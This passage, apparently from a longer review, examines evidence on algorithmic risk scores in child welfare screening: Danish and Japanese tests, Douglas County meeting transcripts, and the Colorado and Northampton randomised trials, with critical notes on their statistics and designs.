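The Danish developers measured how well their model predicted later events, as the What Works team did in England, while the Japanese test measured agreement with experts. That measure has the same weakness as predicting placements, because both treat staff judgements as correct. If a Japanese manager misjudged a family, a score that reflected the real danger would count as an error.

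The managers in Japan also knew the cases already. The form on which centres submitted each case asked what had happened to the child afterwards, and a manager who knows that a child came to harm is likely to judge a low score wrong. The centres chose the cases for variety, so the 41% that scored too low can't be used to estimate how often the tool would underrate children in daily work. The Danish pilot ran after normal casework had ended, so a worker who raised a rating from 4 to 8 changed nothing for the child, and the pilot did not show whether the same worker would have ordered an urgent visit.

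A test on old cases also cannot show whether busy staff will look at the score. Mie Prefecture has used a different tool, from the company AiCAN, in all its centres since 2020. In February 2022 a nursery there reported a bruise on a small girl, and staff decided against custody. The tool's result came a day later and showed that centres had taken the child into custody in 39% of similar past cases. The girl died in May 2023, and news reports gave the impression that staff had trusted the 39%, but Kishimoto and Kudo explain that the decision came before the figure. The prefecture's review found from login records that neither the caseworker nor their manager had opened the result on the day they decided. Mie responded by telling staff to check the AI's assessment every time.

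## Douglas County: what teams said when they saw the score

The Danish and Japanese tests used cases that staff had already decided. In Douglas County, Colorado, researchers recorded teams as they triaged live referrals, some with a risk score and some without. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues transcribed 41 of these meetings, which covered 207 referrals, and found only two decisions that a high score had changed (*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, 2026).

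### The tool

Douglas County is a fast-growing suburb of Denver, with about 346,000 residents in 2018 and the lowest poverty rate in Colorado. In 2017 it commissioned a tool from Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre in Auckland, which had worked on Allegheny's. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how the developers began by scoring old referrals. Staff had investigated 46% of the children with a score of 1, and only 0.3% of those went into care within two years. They had screened out more than 40% of the children with a score of 20, and 27% of those were referred again and placed in care within two years. The second finding is more worrying, because a visit to a low-scoring family may be justified even if the child stays at home.

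The Douglas County Decision Aide went live in February 2019. Like Allegheny's model, it gives a score from 1 to 20 for the chance of removal within two years. Its 460 predictors come mainly from child welfare and benefits records and include no criminal records. It uses only who is involved in the current referral, not what the caller alleged, so the bruise on the seven-year-old's arm would not affect the score.

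When the researchers made their recordings, the chance of removal was less than 5% for children scoring below 9 and 35% for children scoring 20. The developers set the 20 score bands using referrals from the whole Denver area. Families in Douglas County tend to be at lower risk, so a score of 12 is well above the middle of the local range.

### Twelve minutes per referral

Colorado requires a team meeting for most referrals. In Douglas County, a supervisor and at least two caseworkers meet as a "RED team" (read, evaluate, direct), with different members each day. They first look up the family's earlier contact with child welfare services and the parents' court records, which took an average of 3.1 minutes in the recorded meetings. They then read the current report (4.5 minutes) and discuss whether to investigate (2.8 minutes). Teams assigned to use the score open it only after making an initial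 decision, then make a final one. The average referral took about 12 minutes, though some took one minute and others 40.

The county had debated whether to show teams the score first or last. Showing it first might save time and stop teams from looking only for evidence that fitted their first impression. But some people feared that a team that saw a high score first would screen the referral in without further thought, and showing it last might encourage teams to think harder. The county tried both orders over four weeks and chose to show the score last. The developers' report describes feedback from staff but doesn't compare their decisions under the two orders, so it doesn't show how much the order mattered.

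Workers in the Danish pilot also judged each case before seeing the score, and they revised 21% of their ratings. But they were choosing a number from 1 to 10, which is easier to adjust than a decision whether to investigate. A Douglas County team had also just agreed on its decision as a group, and reversing it meant reopening the discussion while the next referral waited.

All caseworkers attended a mandatory three-hour training session, which covered how the developers built the model and how well it predicted, and they practised on old referrals. Trainers told them that the score summarised a family's history, was not based on the current allegation and did not determine the decision. In rehearsals about three months before the launch, staff agreed that the score helped them look beyond the allegation and think more critically.

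In the recorded meetings, staff seemed much less sure what the score meant. One caseworker explained a high score by saying "there's a lot of risk factors". Others admitted they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the model used.

### Agreement, middling scores and disagreement

Teams welcomed scores that matched their decision. When a referral they had just closed got a low score, they said it "makes sense" or "sounds about right" and moved on. One caseworker said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good." Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a team questioned a score that matched its decision.

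Some scores deserved questioning even when they agreed with the team's decision. A family with no records will usually score low because the model has little data to use. A team that closes such a referral and then sees a score of 1 has learned hardly anything new, but may feel reassured.

Scores in the middle of the range frustrated the teams. After a difficult discussion, one team saw an 8 and a member said it was "probably about how we're feeling. It's like, eh?" Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen showed the percentage of children at that level who had entered care next to the score, but none of the teams discussed it. They could have agreed to investigate above a certain percentage. But the percentages in the middle of the scale were close together, so they might not have helped much.

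When a score contradicted a team's decision, its members usually looked for faults in the score. They gave three kinds of explanation:

- *Too much history.* A team that closed a referral with a score of 19 said that the earlier concerns "are from the past" and that the agency had already investigated them. Another team was going to investigate an injury to a child in a fight with their mother, and a caseworker guessed that without the family's record the score "would be a 1".
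- *The wrong weight on certain facts.* A team thought that a score was too high "probably because of the alcohol", though the report said that the parents had been sober for two weeks.
- *No knowledge of the present situation.* One team thought that a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. The current report concerned a new step-parent.

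The first and third explanations match how the tool works, and call screeners in Allegheny gave similar ones.

The explanation about alcohol was probably wrong. The model does not use the allegation, so drinking described in the current report could not have raised the score, although earlier referrals about alcohol may have counted. Caseworkers also expected parents' criminal records to raise scores, but the model's data did not include them. The caseworkers had just read those records and seem to have assumed that the model used them too.

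### The two decisions that changed

In one case, the report alleged physical abuse but lacked important information, and the team decided to screen it out. The score was 16. One caseworker then asked the others to reconsider, saying, "The only thing that is keeping me on the fence is the lacerations." A colleague replied that the cuts could have come from scratching. The first caseworker answered that this was the reason for hesitating, because the person who reported the cuts could not rule out abuse. The team changed its decision.

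The score of 16 seems to have made the team less willing to close the referral while in doubt, although it contained no information about the cuts. Until they saw it, they had not thought the possibility of abuse was enough to justify a visit. This is a sensible use of a score based on history, because it settled a case that the current report had left open. The paper does not report what happened to the child afterwards, so it cannot show whether the visit was needed.

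The other case concerned an allegation of sexual abuse. The team had closed the referral because the child already had another one open. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said "I don't feel comfortable", and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral to propose a single investigation of both. The score may have prevented the new concern from being overlooked.

In both cases, a high score led a team to investigate a referral it had planned to close. No team closed a referral because of a low score.

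### No detectable link, and the wider trial

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate when the score was higher. They found no significant link (p = 0.72) and concluded that the score had not led teams to reconsider, apart from isolated cases.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimated effect of each extra point was close to zero, but the margin of error was wide. The odds that a team would investigate a child with the highest score, 20, could have been anywhere from about a sixth to three times the odds for a child with the lowest score, 1. The test also cannot separate the effect of seeing a score from the effect of the facts behind it. Teams that read a long family history might investigate more often even without seeing a score, which would create a link between scores and investigations that the tool had not caused.

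Existing casework may also explain the absence of a link. Families with long histories are more likely to have a social worker already, and Colorado lets staff deal with a new concern within an open assessment. Teams gave this kind of reason for closing four referrals despite the score, so a child with a score of 19 who is screened out may still be getting attention.

A randomised trial can measure the effect of the score more directly. Douglas County ran one for a year from February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, and the transcripts come from that trial. Each morning, an administrator used an online randomiser to decide which teams would see scores. Researchers at Cornell University, who had not helped build the tool, ran the evaluation.

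Eiermann and colleagues summarise the results, which three of them (Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman) published in 2025. Teams that could see the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals, with no matching change for low-risk ones. This fits the transcripts, where both decisions that changed went from closing the referral to investigating it. The researchers suggest that caseworkers worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit. If so, a score used as advice will tend to add investigations without removing any.

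The trial may understate the tool's effect. The county drew its teams from the same pool of about 30 front-line staff and 10 supervisors and managers, so a caseworker could see scores one day and sit in a team without them the next. If seeing scores made that caseworker pay more attention to family history even on days without them, the comparison teams would have changed too, narrowing the gap between the two groups.

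The evidence from the recordings is limited because 11 of the 52 were lost, the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching, and the meetings took place soon after the launch. Only some of the 207 referrals went to teams with access to the score. If about half did, as in the trial overall, teams changed their minds on roughly 2% of the referrals for which they had the score.

### A county with scores only in the morning

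*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a larger, unnamed county in the western United States that launched a similar tool in December 2021. Vaithianathan helped develop that county's tool. It appears closely related to Douglas County's, since the developers fitted both to 221,519 records with 460 predictors.

Douglas County's screening teams meet for an hour and discuss up to four referrals. They can screen a referral out, send it for an informal family assessment, or send it for a formal investigation that may put a parent's name on a state register. Because of a technical fault in the case management system, the score could appear only in morning sessions. Haim and Vaithianathan treated this as a natural experiment, using about 130,000 records of children referred from 2020 to 2023.

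The reported effects of showing teams the score were small. Teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of those they did screen in to the informal track, but they did not investigate more high-risk referrals. Teams used the tool more over time, but its effects shrank. Staff may have learned from it or learned to disregard it, or its predictions may have become less accurate.

The design does not support these conclusions well. The paper's abstract describes a difference-in-differences study, which compares the gap between two groups before and after a change, as Rittenhouse and colleagues did with Black and white screen-in rates in Allegheny. Here that requires knowing which sessions met in the morning before the launch. According to the paper's discussion of its limitations, the county's unreliable timestamps made a difference-in-differences estimate "impossible to implement".

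That leaves a comparison of morning and afternoon teams after the launch. Morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was 11 in both. If the tool caused this gap, it raised the screening rate by 11 percentage points, which contradicts the paper's main finding. If the gap existed before the launch, there is no way to tell how much the tool widened or narrowed it. Staff also chose sessions to suit their own timetables, so the morning teams may have included different people.

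The paper's other comparisons do not settle the direction of the effect either. The table gives the percentages before any statistical adjustment.

| Comparison | Screened in with the score | Screened in without it |
|---|---|---|
| Morning and afternoon sessions after the launch | 48% | 37% |
| Teams that did and did not consult the score, all 12,243 records after the launch | 46% | 39% |
| Teams that did and did not use the score, 6,845 records | 45% | 52% |
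| Score available and not available, 22,792 records from before and after the launch | 44% | 47% |

Differences between the samples may explain some of this, but the paper does not reconcile them. It also reports that, when teams used the tool, children were 3 points less likely to be referred again within two years in one analysis and 5 points more likely in another. The adjusted estimates for low-risk referrals suggest fewer investigations, but they cannot make up for the missing labels.

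One part of the study avoids the problem by comparing referrals with almost the same estimated risk that appeared on screen in different colours. The screen coloured each score from green to red, and Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just above and just below each of the four colour boundaries. Referrals just above the boundary between orange and red were screened in and formally investigated more often than those just below it. The other boundaries had no effect, except a small one in the opposite direction at the bottom of the scale. With four boundaries and two outcomes, one or two results could be chance, but the orange-to-red result agrees with the Douglas County transcripts, where only extreme scores got much attention.

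### Judgement, training or the tool

Teams may ignore a score for good reason. By law, they must decide whether the allegation meets the threshold for an investigation, and the score takes no account of the allegation. Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, interviewed and observed staff in two counties that used such a tool in team meetings. Supervisors valued the tool as extra information, but staff said it did not fit the content of referrals or the legal requirements. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score predicts removal better than screening decisions do, but this does not prove that screeners have bad judgement, because they are not trying to predict removal.

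But Douglas County teams used their knowledge to look for faults in a score only when they disagreed with it, and some of the faults they named did not exist. A team that can always find a reason to dismiss a score will also dismiss correct ones.

Better training could fix part of this. Staff who knew that the model had no criminal records could use the score as a summary of child welfare history and weigh the court records separately. The recordings suggest that practice at reading the percentage beside the score would help more than a longer lecture on statistics. Training would not solve everything, however, because teams had already learned from the trainers that the score ignored the current allegation, and they objected to it for that reason.

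The score has some predictive value. In the developers' data, children who had ever scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as others to be in a later case involving a death or near-death. For Black children the figure was only 1.4, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no difference. But the score may add little to what a team already knows. Douglas County's teams had spent three minutes reading the family's history, and they often guessed the score before opening it. One caseworker said of a family with 29 earlier referrals that the score "is gonna be up there". A score that staff can often predict is most useful when it surprises them, but that was when they argued with it.

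These explanations can all be partly true, and the balance probably depends on the setting. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper, uses national data for 2010 to 2023 and reaches almost the opposite view. It argues that workers short of time default to the algorithm's recommendation, and points to a substantial fall in the share of investigations that confirm maltreatment. The data do not show why the share fell, so there could be other causes. Still, a lone call worker with a queue of calls may well rely on a score more than three colleagues would with 12 minutes and a supervisor in the room.

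Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could give high scores more weight by investigating by default unless the team gives reasons not to, much as Allegheny does. That would increase the score's influence, but it wouldn't show whether that influence is good. To find out, researchers would need to follow the children, especially those whose high scores a team dismissed, and compare them with similar children whose teams saw no score. The Douglas County transcripts cover too few referrals for that, but *Better Together?* reports that a larger trial in another county followed children's health and found gains.

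## Two randomised trials of showing workers a score

Two randomised trials have tested what happens to children when staff can see a risk score. In a large Colorado county, children whose screening team could see a score later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds that researchers link to abuse and neglect, although the teams did not investigate more families. In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, supervisors who could see a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, and later referrals fell.

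### The Colorado trial

Marie-Pascale Grimon of Stockholm University and Christopher Mills of the University of Notre Dame ran the Colorado trial from November 2020 to March 2022 and describe it in *Better Together?*. The county is one of the state's largest, with a population that is 92% white and a median household income about 15% above the national figure. Three or four teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new referrals, and they screen in about 30%.

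Rhema Vaithianathan's centre in Auckland built the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20 for a child's chance of removal within two years. The developers fitted the model to about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child on one referral, and its AUC is 0.76. Most of its predictive power comes from the family's past contact with child welfare. The model does not use the current allegation, because the text of a new referral never reaches the state servers where it runs. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register where economists describe experiments in advance, teams also received a chart of past removal rates at each score, from below 0.5% at a score of 1 to 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. In practice teams seem to have discussed only the score, as they did in Douglas County.

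A team member read out the caller's report, someone opened the tool, and the team talked until everyone agreed. Unlike Douglas County's teams, the team had no initial decision to defend when the score appeared. That may be one reason the score made more difference in this trial, though no one has tested this.

Managers encouraged teams to use the tool but did not require it. Teams recorded the score for at least 73% of the children whose score they could see. In training, staff had worked through examples that showed why they should not rely on the score alone. A clear allegation of sexual abuse legally requires an investigation, even if the child has no history and whatever the score. A child with a long history may score very high even when the new report alleges nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

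The trial randomised households, which it identified by each child's mother. The software either showed a household's scores or left them blank at its first referral, and did the same at any later one. In Douglas County's trial, the allocation changed with the day's team, so a family referred twice could have a score the second time but not the first. Keeping the allocation fixed let Grimon and Mills compare children whose teams could always see a score with children whose teams never could. The final sample had 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams could see scores for 2,583 of the children and not for the other 2,098.

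### Measuring harm from hospital records

Removals and new referrals depend partly on what the agency and its informants do, so Grimon and Mills looked for evidence of harm in records from hospitals across Colorado. They linked these records to the children and counted six kinds of visit. Most of the six are indirect signs of maltreatment, because doctors explicitly record it in very few cases. For example, an avoidable emergency visit, such as one for badly managed asthma, may point to neglect.

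For each of the six counts, the researchers took the child's number of visits, subtracted the average for children without the tool, and divided by the standard deviation. They averaged the six results and rescaled that average in the same way to get a "harm index". A child with an index of 1 is one standard deviation above the comparison group's average. The researchers left out visits in the first 30 days after the referral, because an investigator may send a child to hospital for an old injury. For scale, the index was 0.46 higher for children who went into foster care during the trial than for those who did not.

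Access to the tool lowered the harm index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The table gives the change in each kind of visit.

| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.335 |
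| Exposure to drugs or other substances | 7.9 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six numbers fell, but none of the falls is statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval for injuries runs from about 43% fewer to 2% more, and the interval for the combined index runs from almost no effect to a fall of 0.1. The agreement between the rows is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one visit for a broken arm can count both as high priority and as an injury.

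Much of the difference came from a few children with very frequent visits. The tool cut the share of children in the top 1% of the harm index by 60% (p = 0.004). About 47 children were in that top 1%, roughly 31 from the smaller comparison group and 16 from the tool group. The result matters because they included most of the children for whom a doctor recorded maltreatment, but Grimon and Mills did not plan this test in advance.

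The records offer little evidence that families had fewer visits because contact with social workers made them wary of hospitals. About 41% of children in the comparison group had at least one hospital visit, and the share in the tool group was only half a percentage point lower. Lower-priority visits did not fall either. For 11% of the children in the tool group, teams looked for a score and found none, and these children fared no better than the comparison group. This is consistent with the score itself having mattered, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in so small a group.

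### The same number of investigations, for different children

Teams with the tool investigated about as many children as teams without it, and did not investigate more of those with high scores. In both groups, a child with a score of 20 was about as likely to be investigated as a child with a low score.

This is plausible because, as in Douglas County, teams decide mainly on the allegation, which the score leaves out, and many high-scoring families already have a social worker. Of the children with the highest scores, 30% had been through an investigation in the past year, so another visit might have added little.

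Yet teams with the tool seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Grimon and Mills tested this in four ways:

- *Children whose cases teams closed.* Their later harm index was 0.06 lower when the team had seen a score, though this result is significant only at the 10% level.
- *Injuries found by investigators.* Investigators, who did not see the score, found an injury in about 6% of the children they visited without the tool and 11% with it.
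- *Earlier hospital visits.* Among children scoring 16 to 20, teams without the tool tended to investigate those with fewer recent hospital visits, the reverse of what one would want. With the tool, this tendency disappeared. The teams could not see medical records in either case.
- *Predicted harm.* Grimon and Mills built their own forecast of each child's harm index from everything known before the decision, including hospital history. Investigations moved towards children with higher forecasts, again only at the 10% level.

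Closed cases are the most direct evidence, because the agency did not visit those families. If their children fared better, the most likely reason is that the teams had picked safer cases to close.

Better selection can explain the overall result only if investigations help children a good deal. Closed cases made up about 70% of the sample. Randomisation gave both groups the same average risk at the start, so if the closed cases were 0.06 standard deviations safer than the comparison group's, the investigated ones must have been about 0.14 riskier. Yet they ended up with slightly less harm than the investigated children in the comparison group. The visits must therefore have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than the comparison group's visits did, which is more than a third of the gap between children who entered foster care and the rest. This is possible because a visit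 can lead to treatment, a safety plan or the departure of a violent partner. But the trial did not measure this effect directly, and each of these estimates has a wide margin of error.

Another piece of evidence for this explanation is weaker than it appears. Grimon and Mills drew 1,000 random subsets of the children and found that overall harm fell most in the subsets where closed cases improved most, with a slope of 0.72. But closed cases make up 70% of the children in the overall figure, so chance differences between subsets would produce a slope of about 0.7 even if the tool had no effect.

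#### How a score without the allegation could help

Grimon and Mills offer a small mathematical model of why a score based on history might improve judgements about a new allegation. Each child has a true risk *r*. The workers perceive a blurred version of it, *m = r + ε*, where *ε* is noise from a muddled call or a misread file. Their best estimate of the risk is

(1 − γ)α + γm,

where *α* is the average risk among all children and *γ* is the reliability of what they perceive. Reliability is the variance of *r* divided by the sum of the variances of *r* and *ε*.

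Suppose the average risk is 5 and the team perceives a child's risk as 1. If the noise has the same variance as risk, *γ* is 0.5 and the best estimate is 3. If the tool cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter, *γ* rises to 0.8 and the estimate drops to 1.8. The team gives less weight to the average and more to what it knows about this child, and the variance of its errors falls by 60%.

The model could also explain why a tool might both protect low-risk children from needless visits and identify children in danger. But it assumes that the score reduces noise, which is the point in question. Grimon and Mills used notes from the teams' meetings to study what teams did with the score.

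### What the discussion notes recorded

During each meeting, one worker typed the main points into a shared document. In one example, the team recorded scores of 8, 2 and 1 for three children. It noted that there were no marks or bruises and that the family had used a crisis centre, then closed the referral and offered voluntary help.

Software sorted the notes from about 11,000 referrals into 131 topics. Grimon and Mills then tested whether the topics alone could be used to predict which teams had seen a score. The predictions were only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.55, so the tool changed the discussions a little.

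To find out what had changed, they counted words in two groups:

| Subject | Examples of words counted | Share of notes without the tool | Increase with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family structure | "sibling", "other child", "custody" | 59.2% | 4.1 points | 0.059 |
| Time and recent change | "prior", "new", "current", "immediate", "sober" | 65.1% | 4.3 points | 0.039 |

The increase in words about time was clearest among children with middling or high scores, who had a history to compare with the present. Grimon and Mills conclude that the score drew workers' attention to information it did not contain, such as who had custody now and whether things had got worse. For the seven-year-old with the bruised arm, a score based on the family's record might have prompted somebody to ask what was new, which was the mother's partner.

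The word counts could also reflect teams explaining why they dismissed a score. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues heard teams dismiss high scores by saying that the concerns were old. A note-taker who wrote "high score due to prior history, no current concern" would have used two of the words on the list while dismissing the score. Counting words cannot distinguish such a note from one that records fresh thought about the family. The notes also vary greatly in detail, and Grimon and Mills chose the two groups of words with the tool's likely effects in mind.

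The hospital results add some support to the idea that score and notes complement each other. The fall in harm came almost entirely from difficult referrals. Harm fell by about 0.10 in the roughly half of cases where the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear" or "unknown", and not at all in the others. The pattern was similar for discussions that lasted 15 minutes or more, and for children who had been to hospital in the previous six months. Children in difficult cases had more harm to prevent, which explains part of the contrast. Still, the pattern resembles the Douglas County referral in which a hesitant team decided to investigate a child's cuts because of a score of 16.

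The design may have helped. Teams already had access to nearly everything the model used, so the tool saved them the work of summarising a long record. They also knew that the score left out the allegation, and at the end of the trial supervisors could still explain correctly that it covered only history. Grimon and Mills argue that an agency may get better decisions by keeping some information out of the score for staff to assess themselves. Their trial cannot test this, because no team saw a score that included the allegation.

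### Teams with the tool against the score alone

If the score predicts harm and teams did not follow it, children might have done better had the score made the decisions. The county could not test this, because the law requires investigations of some low-scoring children and forbids investigations of some high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills instead used children from the comparison group to estimate what would have happened.

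The researchers ranked these children by score and supposed that the agency had investigated the top 30%, the same share that staff had chosen. This placed each child in one of four groups.

| | Score would investigate | Score would close |
|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated | Outcome known | Assume the child would have done just as well without the visit |
| Staff closed | Subtract an assumed benefit from the child's harm | Outcome known |

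The top-right assumption favours the score because it treats every visit that would have been skipped using the score as useless. For the bottom left, Grimon and Mills tried a range of possible benefits from a visit. If a visit lowers harm by 0.5 and the child's index was 0.8, the imagined index is 0.3. A child who had no hospital visits stays at the minimum, because there is nothing left to prevent.

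Even with these generous assumptions, the score alone did no better than teams with the tool. For any benefit below one standard deviation, the teams' results were slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison therefore gives no reason to replace the teams' decisions with the score. It also doesn't prove that teams with the tool do better than the score alone, although Grimon and Mills lean towards that conclusion. The method assumes that every investigation has the same effect, whereas their explanation of the trial's results depends on some children gaining more from investigation than others.

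They then asked whether a default like Allegheny's, which makes staff justify closing a high-scoring case, would have added anything. Among children with a score of 20 whose cases teams closed, the harm index was almost 0.6 above average without the tool and 0.1 above average with it (p = 0.070 for the difference). A default could therefore have prevented many mistakes by teams that couldn't see the score, but few by teams that could. Few children had both a score of 20 and a closed case, so this is only tentative evidence for agencies choosing between advice and a default.

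Estimating who would face investigation requires fewer assumptions. Following the score alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic children and more children from families on food stamps than staff investigated by themselves. Gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smaller for teams with the tool than under the score alone, although several estimates are imprecise. This agrees with the Allegheny research, in which staff narrowed the racial gap that the score alone would have produced.

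### How firm the Colorado results are

The estimated fall in injuries was 29% in an earlier draft and 21% in the February 2026 version. Between the drafts, Grimon and Mills dropped 544 children whose referrals had gone to an overflow meeting where nobody used the tool. Including these children had produced a misleading, marginally significant result suggesting that teams investigated fewer high-scoring children when they had a score. Removing children who could not have benefited from the tool would normally make a real effect look larger, so this correction does not obviously explain the smaller fall in injuries.

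The results on inequality were also corrected. In the comparison group, girls, Hispanic children and children from poorer families experienced more harm than others, and the gap for Black children was large but uncertain. The tool narrowed these gaps by an estimated 55% to 82%. An earlier draft reported strong statistical evidence for this (p < 0.01), but this came from an error in how a statistics program handled the test. After the correction, none of the changes is statistically significant, with p-values from 0.10 for girls to 0.55 for Black children.

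The evidence on how the tool affected investigations of Black children comes from a very small sample. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some of the groups that Grimon and Mills compared had as few as 23. Among children with below-average scores, their regression implies that teams investigated about 69% of Black children and 27% of others without the tool, and about 32% and 30% with it. That fall is large, but it shrinks by nearly half and is no longer significant when they add race from hospital records. It is also not significant in the test they had registered, which uses the full range of scores. Across all Black children, the estimated fall in the gap was 13 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include no change. This evidence is promising but much less secure than the finding on harm.

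FREOPP, an American think tank that favours such tools, said in June 2026, without these reservations, that Colorado's models had reduced racial disparities. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), also promotes predictive models. An agency that adopts a score in the hope of narrowing a racial gap should measure the gap itself, since evidence from 170 children in a mostly white county can't establish whether scores narrow it.

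#### Faults in the randomisation

Software errors affected the randomisation. The software overwrote the original allocation of 238 children, and Grimon and Mills excluded them. An attempted repair in March 2021 caused two further problems. When a referral brought together children from both groups, the software gave the whole household access to the tool, which moved 80 children out of the comparison group. It also began to allocate children with no recorded mother individually. A family with three such siblings stayed in the comparison group only if all three were allocated to "no score", a chance of 1 in 8 instead of 1 in 2.

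Grimon and Mills adjusted for the number of siblings in the affected families, and the two groups looked similar on the characteristics they checked, including earlier hospital visits. Under the harshest assumption about the 80 children who switched, that none had harmful visits, the estimated effect on the harm index fell from 0.050 to 0.041 and its p-value rose to 0.10.

#### Choices about the index

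Most of the uncertainty comes from the index. The AEA RCT Registry entry lists the main kinds of hospital visit but not how to combine them. The researchers specified these kinds in detail on 22 September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the records. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that the method of combining them was not specified, and they report several alternatives. Weighting the six counts differently gives p-values of about 0.05. Counting each visit once, however many categories it falls into, gives 0.10. The direction of the effect never changes, so whether a p-value falls just above or below 0.05 should not matter much. The trial provides fairly good evidence that access to the score reduced harm, but weak evidence about how much.

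The researchers' estimate of the tool's savings depends heavily on a single result. They put the tool's cost at about $280,000 over two years and the public cost of maltreatment at no less than $62,500 per child. Multiplying the $62,500 by 20 fewer children with extreme harm gives savings of $1.25 million. The figure of 20 comes from the unplanned test on the top 1%, and many of these children had probably suffered maltreatment before. Even a quarter of the savings would cover the tool's cost, as Grimon and Mills point out, but only if the true effect is near the estimate.

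### Northampton County

Northampton County, in eastern Pennsylvania, uses a score called the Northampton Decision Aid Tool, which FREOPP says is meant to support both hotline screening and quality assurance. Researchers in the county's trial followed 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received the score alongside the usual case records. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report that access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later referrals for maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

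The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so readers cannot tell from it whether the trial was large enough to detect a change in the racial gaps.

In both trials, staff used the score while keeping the final decision, but they used it differently. Northampton's supervisors did more for the children the model ranked highest. Colorado's teams barely changed how they treated high scorers as a group, but seem to have chosen differently among them.

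### Why removals rose in only one trial

The Colorado trial found no effect on removals, but it could easily have missed one. About 3.5% of children in the comparison group entered foster care, and the estimated effect was an increase of 0.3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1.2 points to a rise of 1.7, which would increase removals by almost half. Grimon and Mills calculated that their trial had about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change. Northampton's result also concerns the children at highest risk, while the Colorado figure is an average over all children, most of whom were never likely to enter care.

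The score may also have reached the people who influence removals in only one of the two counties. In Colorado, it was available only at the meeting that decided whether to investigate, and investigators did not normally see it. In Northampton, supervisors saw it beside the case records when deciding where to look more closely, which is nearer to the decisions about services and placement. According to an AEA RCT Registry entry that appears to describe the Northampton trial, the researchers planned to compare investigators by how far they trusted the algorithm beforehand. This comparison would make sense only if they expected the score to affect the investigation as well as the screening.

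If Northampton's model predicts removal, as the Allegheny and Colorado models do, supervisors who see the score at that stage could also help make its predictions come true. Allegheny reduces this risk by hiding the score from investigators. A trial can still measure whether children benefit, because it compares similar children with and without the score, but the model's apparent accuracy in daily use would be misleading.

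### Whether more placements are a benefit

A placement can protect a child from a dangerous home, but it also separates the child from their family. Whether a rise in placements is good or bad depends on which children staff had been leaving at home, and people who work in the field disagree about that.

Font and Putnam-Hornstein (2026), in *Foster care, in CT and elsewhere, is getting a bad rap*, argue that caseworkers have strong reasons not to place children. Putnam-Hornstein helped to build the Allegheny tool. If they are right, a score that persuades supervisors to act on the most worrying families may correct too much reluctance to place children. Philadelphia's experience suggests the opposite danger, that children are removed needlessly. Philadelphia City Council's *Special Committee on Child Separations in Philadelphia* (2022) reported that the city removed 8.5 children per thousand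 in 2017, three times New York's rate and four times Chicago's, with no sign that its children were safer. The committee argued that needless removals overload caseworkers, who are then less likely to find the few children in real danger. Comparisons between cities cannot prove this, since cities also differ in poverty, drug use and much else.

Neither argument settles the Northampton case, where the extra placements went to the children whom the model ranked highest. Those placements could account for some of the fall in later referrals, so the fall is not clear evidence of benefit. Suppose that half of a group of 100 high-risk children would be referred again if they stayed at home, and that nobody refers children in foster care. If staff place 20 of the 100, the agency receives 40 new referrals. If the score leads them to place 30, it receives 35. Referrals fall by an eighth because ten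 fewer children are living at home, even if services have made no family safer.

The Colorado results are another reason for caution about this measure. Hospital harm fell there, but new referrals fell by only about 5%, well within what chance could produce. Referrals from the police, which investigators confirm relatively often, fell by 12.5%, while those from schools and other education staff rose by 7.6%, and neither change was significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that new referrals are a noisy measure of how children are doing. Families who see more of social workers also see more of the people who report concerns, so help can increase referrals even when it makes children safer.

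Baron and colleagues hoped to obtain hospital records, according to a registry entry that seems to belong to the Northampton trial. They could use those records to check whether the highest-risk children had fewer injuries in the group whose workers saw scores. School records could show how the children placed in care were getting on. Comparing all high-risk children in the two groups, whether or not they were placed, would avoid having to guess which placements the score had caused.

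## Models that read case notes

In the Colorado trial, the score summarised a family's history and the team supplied everything else, including what the caller had said. Other researchers have also given the software the written account. Adding text improved predictions a little in some studies and not at all in others, and some of the results concern decisions that staff make long after triage. Similar software now also summarises and drafts notes, so it affects workers who never see a score.

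### Turning a note into numbers

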